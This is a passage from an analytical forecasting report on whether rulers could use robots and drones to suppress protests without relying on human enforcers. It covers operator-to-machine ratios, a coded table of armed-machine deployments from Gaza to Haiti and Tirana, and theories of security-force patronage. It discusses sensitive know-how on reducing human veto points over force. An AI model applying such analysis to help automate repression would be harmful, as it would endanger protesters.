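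The formula also assumes that no two machines need help at once. If two do, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that including such waits in a drone simulation cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 per cent. The main cause was operators losing track of what was happening. The cut was still 36 per cent with a highly automated system that called on operators only for exceptions. In the quiet-night example, a 36 per cent cut would leave 6.4 robots per operator, so the force would need 8 posts and 40 operators instead of 25.

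Another simplification matters more for crowd control. Crandall and Cummings (2007) assume that each robot has an independent task. The tasks of robots holding a line across a street are interdependent, because when one robot stalls, the others have to cover the gap.

### Robotaxis on a normal day and in a blackout

Driverless taxis are the best public evidence of how many people it takes to run machines outside the laboratory, since companies operate thousands of them every day. The taxis carry no weapons and few people try to stop them, so they probably need fewer staff per machine than a police force would need in a riot.

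The American robotaxi company Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its paper *Advice, not control* (2026). That is 43 vehicles per agent, but the fleet includes cars that are parked, charging or under repair. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If the cars average 15 miles an hour including stops, about 1,600 are driving at once, which gives a better estimate of 23 per agent.

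This also limits how much help the cars can get. Even if the agents were always busy, the average car would get less than three minutes of human attention per hour. A forecaster can do the same calculation for any fleet whose owner reveals how many staff are on duty and how far the machines travel.

The vehicle and agent counts have to come from the same date, though. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) put Waymo's fleet at 3,500 in June. Dividing that by February's 70 agents would give 50 vehicles per agent, but Waymo may have hired more agents by June.

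Filling seventy posts day and night takes about 350 people, or five per post. Shift patterns at other companies suggest that this ratio is about right. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a reply to Senator Edward Markey, describes 12-hour shifts for the staff who assist Aurora's driverless trucks, alternating between four and three days a week. That schedule requires four people per post before absences, and the hours in Tesla's reply imply about 4.5.

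Waymo must need far more than 350 people to run 3,000 cars. In its own letter to Markey, published together with Interiano's, the company calls the agents "a relatively small portion" of the staff supporting the fleet. Waymo gives no total for that staff, which also includes mechanics, security guards and people who get the cars ready for passengers.

Chinese companies report lower figures. According to Human Progress, Pony.ai disclosed in 2025 that it had one remote operator for every 20 vehicles and aimed to reach one for every 30 by the end of the year. Chinese regulators had long required about one for every three, partly because they worried about taxi drivers' jobs. A change in the rules can therefore improve the ratio, and a government could exempt its police from such a rule immediately.

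The most informative figure about the machines is how often they need help, but all seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone simulation study, said in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* that openness would show "how not-capable these systems really are". Her criticism seems too harsh for ordinary traffic if Waymo's staffing numbers are correct, but it is stronger when conditions are bad.

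In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. On the Saturday of the power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed. Waiting cars added to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended the service. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Pony.ai's staff had a similar rush during a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025. One employee spent several hours checking stopped cars and calling passengers, according to KrASIA's *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*.

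Protesters could cause such a rush deliberately by obstructing many machines at once. If all 50 robots in the quiet-night example needed a minute of help at the same time, the five operators would take ten minutes to help them all. A taxi can wait that long at the side of the road. Interiano likewise explains that an Aurora truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. If a police robot pulled over to wait for help, however, it would let the crowd through.

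After the blackout, Waymo began updating its software so that its cars could cross dark junctions more decisively during an outage. The update made human agents less necessary, whereas hiring more of them would have kept people involved. A police force whose machines fail in a riot will face the same choice between adding people and improving the software, and a forecaster would learn more from that choice than from the failure.

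### Advising a machine and steering it

Ratios from different companies are hard to compare because remote staff do different jobs. Waymo's agents answer questions, and the car's software decides whether to follow their advice. Baidu's remote drivers in Wuhan steer, brake and accelerate Apollo Go cars that need help, according to Stanford CIS. Tesla's staff mostly give advice and simple commands, but they can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. While a person is driving one car, they can't look after another, so fan-out falls to one.

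The same distinction determines what would happen if the staff refused to work. A remotely driven car would stop, while Waymo's cars would continue until they met a problem they could not resolve alone. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. Agents still have some influence over the cars. The Senate office's report describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

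One reluctant agent would achieve very little in a system like Waymo's. When an agent logs out, the software gives the task to someone else, and if a whole centre fails, another takes over. The company logs every interaction, measures how quickly and correctly agents respond, and decertifies them instantly for mistakes. The same precautions in a police force would give officers little opportunity to shirk.

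About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. A ruler could also employ supervisors in a distant province or another country, where they would have no relatives in the crowd. The median one-way delay is about 250 milliseconds from Waymo's centres abroad and 150 from its American ones, which makes little difference to someone giving advice. But the Senate office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Distance is therefore a greater obstacle if the ruler's machines need remote steering.

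### The claim that one person can control 96 drones

In March 2026, Chinese state media showed a test of Atlas, a drone swarm system made by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC). According to EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026), one operator could control up to 96 drones.

Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, presents this as CETC's own claim, though he thinks similar claims from China's civilian drone industry make it somewhat more credible. The OECD's *China Demonstrates Autonomous AI Drone Swarm for Military Operations*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, classes the event as a demonstration in which nobody was harmed. These accounts all seem to depend on the same Chinese publicity, so a forecaster should count them as one piece of evidence.

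In the test, the drones had to find and hit a command vehicle among three similar targets. The published accounts mention no jamming or return fire. A test range also has no bystanders, and the drones did not have to stay over the target area for days.

A ratio of 96 to 1 is possible because the operator gives the whole group one instruction and the software divides up the work. The swarm therefore counts as one machine in the fan-out formula. This works while all the drones face the same problem. If twenty of them meet twenty different problems, such as a child running towards one and smoke blinding another, the operator must deal with the problems one at a time or let the software decide.

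The figure also leaves out most of the crew. Each launch vehicle carries 48 drones, so 96 drones need two launch vehicles, plus a command vehicle and a support vehicle. If each vehicle had a crew of three, which is only a guess, there would be 12 people, or eight drones per person. A launcher releases a drone every three seconds, so it is empty in under two and a half minutes and somebody has to reload it. Drones that attack by crashing into their targets can't be reused. So the advertised ratio might hold for a single attack but not for a month of keeping streets clear.

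In the video, CETC's engineers also claim that the drones can complete a mission together without any signal. If this is true, neither jamming nor an operator who changed his mind after launch could stop them.

Atlas is weak evidence that China is heading for level 3, since any army preparing for war would want such a system. An order for it from the People's Armed Police would be much stronger evidence, especially if the order included equipment for use against crowds.

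### Crews in Ukraine, older military drones and police pilots

Drones in actual use have needed far more people. *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it*, by Petraeus and Flanagan, reports that Ukraine assembled 3.5 million drones in a year and might assemble seven million in the next. Yet a crew that flies small attack drones through a video headset commonly has two to four people. One is the pilot, and the others navigate, watch through a second drone or prepare the explosives. There is no official average, but such a crew usually has more people than attack drones in the air.

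Counting all the machines used over a day or a campaign can hide how many people it takes to run each one. Suppose a crew of three uses 30 drones in a day, one after another. Dividing drones by people gives ten per person, which is similar to the ratio for the robots on quiet streets, but at any moment three people are running one drone. A forecaster should reject any ratio calculated this way.

The war also shows that heavy jamming gives an army a strong reason to build machines that need nobody after launch. Petraeus and Flanagan describe how electronic warfare is cutting the links between operators and their drones while Ukrainian engineers rapidly develop software for autonomous navigation. When the link fails, extra operators can't help, and the drone is useless unless it can continue alone.

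Older military drones show how large the gap between the two staffing ratios can be. Drones often needed several operators each, as *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* notes, and military researchers wanted one operator to control several drones instead. Support work took even more people. Around 2011, the US Air Force estimated that keeping one Predator in the air 24 hours a day took roughly 170 people, although only two flew it at any moment. Many of the others maintained the aircraft or studied its video. Software can now do much of the video analysis, but mechanics are much harder to replace.

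Police drones in the United States need fewer people than they used to. In programmes called "drone as first responder", a drone flies from a rooftop to the scene of an emergency call. When Chula Vista, California, began the first such programme in 2018, each flight needed an officer indoors to steer and a second person on the roof to watch the sky. Newer drones take off from automatic docking stations, and suppliers sell systems that let one pilot oversee several aircraft where aviation authorities allow it.

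A permit for one pilot to fly four drones sets a maximum, and police may not be able to maintain that ratio during a large protest. A drone on its way to an address needs little of the pilot's attention, but one following a suspect needs nearly all of it. On a normal day, the pilot may have three drones in transit and one at a scene. If all four are over different parts of the same hostile crowd, the police may need four pilots, who would then count as ordinary enforcers under the refusal test.

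### Signs that fewer people are needed

The most useful number would be how many times per hour each machine needs a human to intervene. Multiplying it by the average length of an intervention in minutes, and dividing 60 by the result, gives the fan-out, which is the number of machines one operator can run. With six one-minute interventions per machine per hour, an operator can run ten machines, and with thirty, only two. Police forces may be as secretive about this as robotaxi companies, but a tender for a control room has to specify how many desks to build. A force that orders 200 armed robots and ten desks expects each operator to run twenty robots, though it may be wrong.

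A forecaster also needs to know the conditions under which any ratio of machines to operators was obtained. In a good exercise, people playing protesters would block and damage many machines at once, and the report would give the number of operators on duty. As a guess, 20 per cent of countries heading for level 3 might show ten or more machines per operator in such an exercise, against 2 per cent of the others, which would be a likelihood ratio of 10. The same claim made at a trade fair, where nobody resists, might have a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

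Those conditions include communications. A government that shuts down mobile networks during an uprising, as Iran did in January 2026, could disconnect its own machines. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that its cars communicate over a private wireless network. A police force could remove this weakness by buying a separate network for its machines, and the purchase might be visible years before an uprising.

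Repairing and rearming drones can take more people than controlling them. If 50 drones must stay in the air and each lands every 20 minutes for a fresh battery and more tear gas, there are 150 landings an hour. If each landing takes three minutes of work, the force needs eight people on duty, or 40 over all shifts, which is more than the 25 operators in the quiet-night example. Docking stations can already recharge drones without help, so a contract for stations that also reload weapons would be an important sign. It also matters whether the technicians work for the police or for a supplier who could withdraw them.

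The last thing to find out is who may authorise force. A rule that a person must approve every use of force may require only a few people. If 50 machines each request approval six times an hour and each decision takes 30 seconds, three people can handle all the requests, and a ruler could easily find three people he trusts.

The machine's default when nobody answers a request for approval is therefore as important as the number of approvers. If the machine holds its fire until someone approves, the approvers can stop it by walking away, but they can't if it is allowed to act after a delay. Manuals and technical specifications are more likely than public policies to state this default, and a change from holding fire to acting would matter even if the number of operators stayed the same.

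## Armed machines at protests and borders

Outsiders rarely see a police force's manuals or control rooms, but when the force uses an armed machine in public, there are usually witnesses and videos, and sometimes wreckage. News reports are hard to compare because journalists use the word "robot" for a bomb carrier that an officer steers, a gun turret that tracks people and a talking traffic signal. A forecaster who wants to know whether machines are taking over enforcers' work therefore has to record the same facts about every deployment.

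### How to record a deployment

Each row of the record covers one force using one type of machine in one place. If the force uses that type of machine there again, the coder (the person who fills in the record) adds a date to the same row. For each row, the coder also answers five questions about the deployment.

| Question | Answers | Rule for doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| What was the setting? | Border, prison, patrol, protest | Go by what the people there were doing. "Patrol" covers all other policing, including raids |
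| What did the machine do? | Watch, warn, block, seize, injure, kill | Record the most severe thing it did, not what it could have done |
| Who decided on force? | A person at the controls, a person approving the machine's choice, the machine, nobody (no force) | Software that only aims has not decided |
| Did enforcers stand beside it? | Yes, no | Yes if people at the scene could have taken over |
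| Did the force repeat the use? | Yes, no | Yes if it used the machine on more than one day |

Coders can also answer "unknown" to any question. If they guess instead, their answers will tend to reflect what they already believe about the country.

The rule on setting matters because place names can mislead. In February 2024, Indian security forces used drones to drop tear gas on farmers at what newspapers called the Shambhu border. This is the boundary between the states of Punjab and Haryana, where the authorities were stopping a march on Delhi, so the setting is a protest. The 2018 Gaza demonstrations took place at a real border, so their setting is both a protest and a border.

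Tear gas counts as blocking if it closes off empty ground and as injuring if it lands on people. An Israeli police spokesman told Channels Television that the drones at Gaza released gas "in areas that we want to prevent protesters from reaching", which would be blocking. But *The Gaza Strip and Israel*, a case study by the civil liberties network INCLO and the medical charity Physicians for Human Rights, repeats a foreign correspondent's account of gas falling on a tent about 500 metres inside Gaza, which held women and children who were not protesting. The coder should go by what happened rather than the stated purpose, and record an injury.

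The record excludes machines seen only at exhibitions or in exercises. AnBot, a Chinese security robot, was only a prototype at an expo in Chongqing when the South China Morning Post described it in 2016. An official at a trade body run by the Ministry of Public Security thought the market for police robots could exceed 10 billion yuan. That was a sign of interest, but all five answers for AnBot stay blank until there is evidence of it working on a street.

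### Eleven deployments

| Deployment | Setting | Function | Who decided on force | Enforcers beside it | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas bomb robot, 2016 | Patrol | Kill | Person at controls | Yes | No |
| Tear-gas drones at Gaza, 2018 | Border, protest | Injure | Person at controls | Yes | Yes |
| Gun turrets at Al-Arub, West Bank, 2022 | Protest | Injure | Person at controls | Yes | Yes |
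| Gun turret in Hebron, West Bank, 2022 | Protest | Unknown | Person at controls | Yes | Unknown |
| Remote guns on South Korea's border | Border | Unknown | Person at controls | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tear-gas drones at Shambhu, India, 2024 | Protest | Injure | Person at controls | Yes | Unknown |
| Explosive drones in Haiti, since 2025 | Patrol | Kill | Person at controls | Often not | Yes |
| Humanoids at Chinese borders | Border | Warn | No force reported | Unknown | Unknown |
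| Traffic robots in China, 2026 | Patrol | Warn | No force | Unknown | Yes |
| Tear-gas drone in Chandigarh, India, August 2026 | Protest | Injure | Person at controls | Yes | No |
| Tear-gas drones in Tirana, Albania, November 2026 | Protest | Injure | Presumably a person | Yes | Perhaps |

The autonomous robots in this table only warn people, and a human operator seems to control each machine that hurts people.

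The Chinese traffic robots are the most autonomous. According to a Reuters report on CP24, the 15 robots in Hangzhou move between fixed positions from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control, although police can monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. Their manufacturer claims they have issued 170,000 warnings since May, or roughly ten per robot per hour. It says nearly 50 robots are in about eight cities and expects almost 200 by the end of the year. The evidence for humanoids at Chinese borders is much weaker. The News International's *AI-powered police robots to fight crime by 2028* mentions in a single sentence that they control traffic there.

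In Haiti, a task force set up by the prime minister has attacked gangs in and around Port-au-Prince with explosive drones since 1 March 2025. Vectus Global, a private military company headed by Erik Prince, supports the task force. Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026) counts at least 1,243 people killed in 141 operations up to 21 January 2026. The organisation knows of no other police campaign that has repeatedly used explosive quadcopters.

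The pilots wear goggles that show the view from the drone and steer it until it explodes, according to Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026). Some strikes hit districts that police could not easily enter, where no officers stood by to do the job if the drone failed. One such district was Simon Pelé, where a drone killed nine children in September 2025 while a gang leader was preparing to hand out gifts.

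Security operations against gangs in Haiti killed at least 1,149 people in the first quarter of 2026, according to the *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) from BINUH, the UN office in the country. Ground operations caused 626 of these deaths, which leaves 523, or 46 per cent, from drone strikes. Il Post reports almost 200 foreign contractors in the task force, and probably not all of them fly drones. So a few hundred people at most, many of them foreigners with no relatives in the city, can now carry out nearly half of the state's killings.

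Drones can't hold the ground they help capture. A clergyman who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that drones had helped the police take a strategic checkpoint on a mountain near Kenscoff, south of the capital. He also said that the police and soldiers lacked the strength to stay and guard the districts they had recently retaken. The government still sends officers in on foot. Reuters' *Haiti police operation kills 34 suspected gang members in capital* (2026) describes a major police operation in November, 20 months after the first drone strikes.

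At Al-Arub, a Palestinian refugee camp, the work is split differently between soldier and machine. Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022), an Associated Press report, describes two guns on a guard tower that fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. A soldier inside the tower chooses the target and the ammunition. Software then tracks the target and fires, adjusting for wind, distance and speed. The soldier can still refuse to choose a target, but he probably can no longer disobey discreetly by aiming to miss.

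Residents of Al-Arub said that the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas. AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, reprinted from the newspaper Haaretz, describes a pilot system above a roadblock in Hebron but doesn't mention it being fired, so its function there is unknown. There is even less evidence for the Korean row. The Associated Press mentions in passing that South Korea has used remote-controlled guns along its border with North Korea. This establishes the setting and that a human operates the guns, but not whether they have hurt anyone.

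### Protests in the past year

Police have used tear-gas drones on at least two protests since the summer of 2026. On 15 August, marchers from the group Qaumi Insaaf Morcha tried to enter Chandigarh, the capital of both Punjab and Haryana, and reach the governor's residence. Police waited behind three layers of barricades and sent up a drone with tear gas when some protesters arrived with swords.

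Hindustan Times' *Faced with swords, Chandigarh police use drones to drop tear gas shells* reports that police used 100 shells that day and threw most of them by hand. The drone can lift 7 to 8 kilograms and a shell weighs about 200 grams, so it could carry at least 35 shells if weight were the only limit. But officials described a clamp that holds only one. Adding a rack that held thirty would be a simple change and would matter more than using a bigger drone. The Israeli system already carries several capsules and can release them one at a time or all together.

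The case in Albania is closer to the event being forecast, because thousands of people gathered in the capital, Tirana, on 28 November to demand that the prime minister, Edi Rama, resign. Militarnyi's *Albanian Police Use Drones to Disperse Anti-Government Protests* (2026) and Kosmo's *Polizei setzt Tränengas-Drohnen ein* (2026) both report that police drones dropped tear gas on them. Police also fired rubber bullets and used water cannon, while masked protesters threw stones and petrol bombs. The crowd brought down and destroyed at least one drone. The organisers intend to go on protesting until Rama resigns, so the drones do not seem to have ended the protests.

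In New Delhi, by contrast, police apparently used drones only for surveillance. Defence24's *Drones, AI and troops in New Delhi* describes how police ran drone footage of youth-led protests through facial-recognition systems to identify organisers, whom they then detained. The drones helped police find opponents, but thousands of paramilitaries still reinforced the police on the ground. India has used tear-gas drones elsewhere, yet its government relied on large numbers of people in the capital when it felt threatened.

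### Why borders and gangs usually come first

A government that wants to try an armed machine will usually use it first on people who can do little about it. Foreigners on the far side of a border can't vote and rarely get a hearing in the government's courts. Gang members frighten people who might otherwise object. When a drone kills the wrong person in a gang district, officials can claim that he belonged to the gang. BINUH, the UN office in Haiti, had received no information that the Haitian authorities had investigated any of the deaths in these drone operations, even those of children.

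Machines are also easier to justify when soldiers or police are in danger. The Israeli army defended its turrets by citing the risk to soldiers, and the inspector general of police in Chandigarh promised to use drones only where his officers might get hurt. This argument is convincing when the force faces gunmen or people with swords, but much less so when it faces students with placards.

Borders are also simpler places to use armed machines. A fence separates the two sides, there are few bystanders, and an army can declare a strip of land off limits and treat anyone in it as an intruder. A square in a capital has shops, journalists and diplomats, and some of the people in it may be relatives of the police. News of an error there spreads by phone within minutes.

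This order makes forecasting harder because a ruler gains most from machines where his enforcers are most likely to refuse. According to Barany, they are most likely to refuse when facing large, peaceful crowds of their own people, not foreigners or armed gangs. A machine at a border therefore shows that the technology works and that the government is willing to use it, but it is weak evidence that the government wants to avoid relying on enforcers who might refuse.

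A country can use tear-gas drones on protesters without first using them at its own borders. There are no reports of Albania using them on its frontiers before November. Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve?* includes a photograph of a device from the drone that came down in Tirana, labelled SPECRYS. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights identify SPECRYS as the Israeli company that makes the launcher for Israel's tear-gas drones. If the label is genuine, Albania bought technology that Israel had already tested. Monitoring Albania's borders alone would have given no warning, but tracking the supplier's customers might have.

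### How a weapon moves from the border to the crowd

Israel used tear-gas drones at Gaza nearly four years before using them on its own citizens. The Border Police confirmed their use at Gaza on 30 March 2018, when one dropped about ten canisters from a height of 10 to 20 metres, according to CTech's *Israel Used Drones to Drop Tear Gas on Gaza Protesters* (2018). Israeli police first used them against Israeli citizens in January 2022, at a demonstration by members of the Bedouin minority in the Negev desert. That April and May, police used them on worshippers at the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem.

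The Israeli army's remote-controlled guns may have spread in a similar way, from Gaza to Hebron. When the Hebron turret appeared, Israel National News noted that the army was already using remote-controlled firing systems at Gaza.

India's Border Security Force introduced a drone tear smoke launcher in 2022 and called it a "potential force multiplier" for law and order work, according to Deccan Herald's *What are Drone Tear Smoke Launchers used by Haryana*. The launcher was in use against farmers by February 2024. Chandigarh followed thirty months later, and its police chief said publicly that the protests in Haryana gave her the idea. Each step was public, so a forecaster who read the first announcement could have had more than a year's warning of the launcher's use against farmers and over three years' warning of its adoption in Chandigarh.

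Several things would show that a weapon is on its way:

- A city police force orders a model that border troops already use, or borrows the troops' pilots.
- The supplier swaps an explosive for tear gas or another less-lethal load.
- Officials cite an earlier deployment as a precedent, as in Chandigarh.
- The authorities widen the category of people they may use it on, for example from gang members to "terrorists" and then to rioters.

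A change in what the drones carry or in official wording would matter most in Haiti, because little else would have to change before the task force could be used on demonstrators. The contractors already know Port-au-Prince from the air, and they spend most of their time in a hotel near the Champ de Mars, a central square where a crowd would be close to their base. There is no sign that the government plans to use them this way, but if it did, a forecaster could not count on the years of warning that Israel and India gave. A new contract that mentioned public order would justify raising the estimate for Haiti at once.

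Other countries may also copy Haiti's use of explosive drones. El Salvador's soldiers brought their own when they joined the fight there in late October, and three of the soldiers died when they mishandled one. If El Salvador's police later fly such drones at home, the forecaster should record that their use has spread from an expedition abroad to domestic policing.

Wreckage is an underrated source of evidence about these machines, and protesters often photograph what they bring down. The label in Tirana also has a serial number, 304. If the maker numbered its units from 1, it had built at least 304, far more than a few showpieces. Many manufacturers start their numbering elsewhere, so one label proves little, but a handful from several countries would allow a rough estimate of the total.

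### What officers beside the machine conceal

The most alarming machines tend to be the least informative indicators. Majumdar's *PLA demonstrates robotic dogs for reconnaissance, combat* describes a 50-kilogram robot dog with a machine gun on its back, which the Chinese army showed to generals in a joint exercise with Cambodia, with soldiers all around it. Security forces in at least three countries have used a less alarming machine, a quadcopter with a clamp, on demonstrators.

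A forecaster can apply the refusal test to a photograph of an armed robot by asking whether the crowd would leave if the officers weren't there, or would tip the robot over and walk on. A robot that police have to surround and protect adds to their work. It may save a few of them from injury, but a ruler who sent it out alone would soon lose it.

Crowds have already shown that these machines are vulnerable. At Shambhu, farmers flew hundreds of kites to catch the drones in the strings, and one farmer told The Tribune that it had worked. They used wet sacks against the gas. Human forces blocked their way, with a line of paramilitaries in front and a line of Haryana police behind. After several hours, the farmers called off their protest for the day and planned to try again. Nobody can say how much the drones contributed. In Tirana, a police drone fell in front of the prime minister's office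 during an earlier student protest that autumn, and officers immediately moved in with tear gas and water cannon.

An armed machine may still be useful when officers stand beside it, because any sensible commander keeps riot police at hand while learning what a new weapon can do. The more important sign is whether the number of officers falls at later protests of a similar size. If a city sends 2,000 officers to the first march with drones, 1,200 to the next and 400 to the one after that, and the crowds still disperse, the drones are probably taking over work that officers used to do. If the number stays at 2,000, the drones are only supplementing the officers.

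Clearing a large protest with machines and no riot police is much stronger evidence that a country is heading for level 3 than using tear-gas drones alongside riot police. If half of the countries heading for level 3 use drones alongside police in the five years before they reach it, and a quarter of other countries do so in a similar period, the likelihood ratio is only 2. If 20 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second clear a large protest with machines alone, the ratio is 20. These numbers are guesses, but a forecaster who gives both events the same weight will raise the alarm far too often.

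Haiti shows that the absence of officers from the scene isn't enough on its own as an indicator either. Officers are often absent from drone strikes there, but each drone in the air needs its own pilot, so the strikes would stop if the pilots refused. The absence of officers becomes worrying when only a few people also control the whole fleet.

### What the press exaggerates and what it misses

Journalists tend to emphasize first uses. Scroll's *Farmers’ protest isn’t the only target of drones* noted that some outlets presented Shambhu as the first time Indian police had dropped tear gas from drones, when the larger story was that security forces had been using drones more and more for years. After Tirana, an opinion piece, *Shqipëria, vendi i parë në Evropë që thyen tabunë* (Burimi, 2026), called Albania the first country in Europe to use such drones on a crowd. That may be true, but a coder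 doesn't need to know, because it isn't covered by the five questions. Whether Albania keeps using them this way is much more important, though it will get far less attention.

Press coverage can make a force's routine use of a machine look like an experiment. If the press reports the first use 90 per cent of the time and each later use 10 per cent of the time, a force that uses tear-gas drones on 20 days will generate only about 2.8 reports (0.9 for the first day and 0.1 for each of the other 19).

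Haiti's campaign suggests this happens in practice. Organisations that kept tallies counted 141 operations, but their count ends in January 2026. The UN's published totals for the months since then give casualties but not the number of operations. BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) reports that explosive drones killed or injured nine people without gang ties between April and June, down from 69 in the previous quarter. The drop could reflect fewer strikes, better aim or a looser definition of gang membership, and an outsider can't tell which.

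Sensational descriptions can also lead coders to put machines in the wrong category. OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint* (2022), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident database, describes a system that tracks and fires at targets autonomously. The manufacturer told the Associated Press that a person always chooses the target. Manufacturers have reasons to say so, but soldiers did sit at the controls. A coder who relied on the database would have recorded the table's first case of a machine deciding to use force.

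Another AI-generated entry, OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026), mentions humanoids for riot control at a Beijing conference. Further down, its explanation describes a staged scene in which a shop robot reacted aggressively to a push, and some altered battery labels. None of these is a police deployment. Databases like this one are useful for finding leads, but the coder has to trace each entry back to a witness, a document or a reporter who was there.

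Small disagreements between sources can also change an answer. Most outlets date the use of tear-gas drones in Tirana to 28 November, while UNN's *In Albania, security forces used drones to drop tear gas grenades* (2026) gives 29 November and adds that officials had not confirmed their use. A careless coder would record drone use on both days and conclude that the police had repeated the tactic.

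It is less clear whether the drone that fell at the student protest carried tear gas. Mesazhi's *Policia përdor dron për të hedhur gaz lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve* describes it as a suspected tear-gas drone that lost control. Radio Nacional's *Protestuesit rrëzojnë dronin e policisë, hidhet gaz lotsjellës dhe ujë me piper* appears to describe the same drone, but says it was monitoring the crowd until protesters brought it down. If Mesazhi is right, Tirana's police had used or tried to use the weapon before November. The table therefore lists the answer as "perhaps", though another piece of wreckage could settle the question.

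Il Post divided the deaths from explosive drones in Haiti by the number of strikes and mistook the result, almost nine, for the number killed by each drone. Human Rights Watch gives the same average, 8.8, per operation, and one operation may use several drones. The difference affects any estimate of how many machines and pilots a campaign needs.

Closed regions are the largest gap in the evidence. Reuters asked Hangzhou's traffic police about their robots, but they didn't reply, and it could not check the company's figures. Nobody could even ask at a Tibetan prison or a North Korean border post. Iran's communications shutdown in January 2026 showed how long a government can delay evidence from its own capital. If reporters find 80 per cent of deployments in an open country and 10 per cent in a closed one, four recorded deployments in the open country imply about five real ones, while one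 in the closed country implies about ten.

Detection rates are never known, so a forecaster should not scale up the counts and treat the result as data. Each country's file should instead show how thorough the search was by listing the languages searched, the hours spent, the organisations with people on the ground, and the last date on which independent reporters could get in. If the row for Tirana is empty after a month of protests on live video, the police probably did not use the machine, but an empty row for Xinjiang is almost no evidence either way.

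Other records can show some of what news coverage misses. Hospitals record injuries from gas canisters that fall from above, courts hear claims for damages, and police forces reorder gas shells when they run out. Newspapers may not report a police force's third order of drone shells, but that order would be better evidence of repeated use than stories about a first flight.

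## Pay and privileges of the security forces

The pay and privileges a ruler gives his officers may show whether he thinks he could manage without them. A repeat order of gas shells for police drones shows that the drones are in use, but not whether he thinks he could do without the officers. Patronage takes money and power that he could keep for himself, and he knows better than any outsider how well his machines work and how far he can trust his men. What he is willing to give them should therefore reflect his own estimate of how much he needs them.

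That estimate is hard to infer from outside. Many rewards never appear in a budget, and governments change the pay of soldiers and police for many reasons. A ruler who needs his enforcers less may also fear them more for a while, and so pay them more.

### How many people a ruler has to pay

*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) outlines selectorate theory, which concerns how rulers distribute rewards. The selectorate is everyone with some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the ruler in office. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, but Saddam stayed in power through the Republican Guard and his own clan.

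A ruler can spend money on public goods, such as health and education, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, which only the ruler's coalition receives. Private goods include corrupt business deals and personal protection from the law, so impunity is a form of reward. The smaller the coalition, the more each member receives from the same budget. A budget of $100 million comes to $2 for each of 50 million citizens, $2,000 for each of 50,000 enforcers, or $200,000 for each of 500 drone operators and engineers.

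A speaker in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* explained that a leader must pay the members of his coalition just enough that they would not gain by defecting to a rival. If a ruler has a budget of $100 million and a coalition of 500 people who would each stay loyal for $50,000, he could pay them $25 million and keep $75 million. Machines that let him rely on fewer people should therefore reduce his total bill, even if each of those people earns far more than an officer used to.

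How much security staff can demand depends on how easily the ruler can replace them. According to Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, defecting is riskier when the selectorate is large compared with the coalition, because the next ruler can do without any particular defector. The staff who run the machines should therefore be able to demand less once the ruler has trained replacements.

*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether the theory's key concepts are useful in autocracies without working institutions for changing leaders, and finds the measurement of both groups flawed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues concede that the groups are difficult to estimate. A forecaster can use the theory to predict whether rewards will rise or fall, but should not use it to estimate the size of a real ruler's coalition. The coalition also differs from the required group, because it can include bankers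 who take no part in repression.

### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem that political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators*, argues that soldiers can demand privileges beyond what the job requires if a ruler relies on them to suppress uprisings. Police and internal security agencies handle everyday repression, but they can't suppress an uprising of several tens of thousands of people, so soldiers are the last resort. Svolik quotes David Hume's 1741 remark that a ruler could drive his subjects like beasts but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

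Soldiers' bargaining power grows with the ruler's need for them. Tunisia's presidents relied on the police, so they could keep the army small, poorly equipped and out of politics. Cuba's governments in the 1930s needed the army to keep order. When President Miguel Mariano Gómez criticised its bloated budget in 1936 and vetoed a bill to expand its role in rural education, the army's chief of staff, Fulgencio Batista, got Congress to remove him. When the ruler's need for the army falls between these extremes, soldiers threaten to intervene and rulers test whether they mean it. Sometimes one side misjudges the other and a coup follows.

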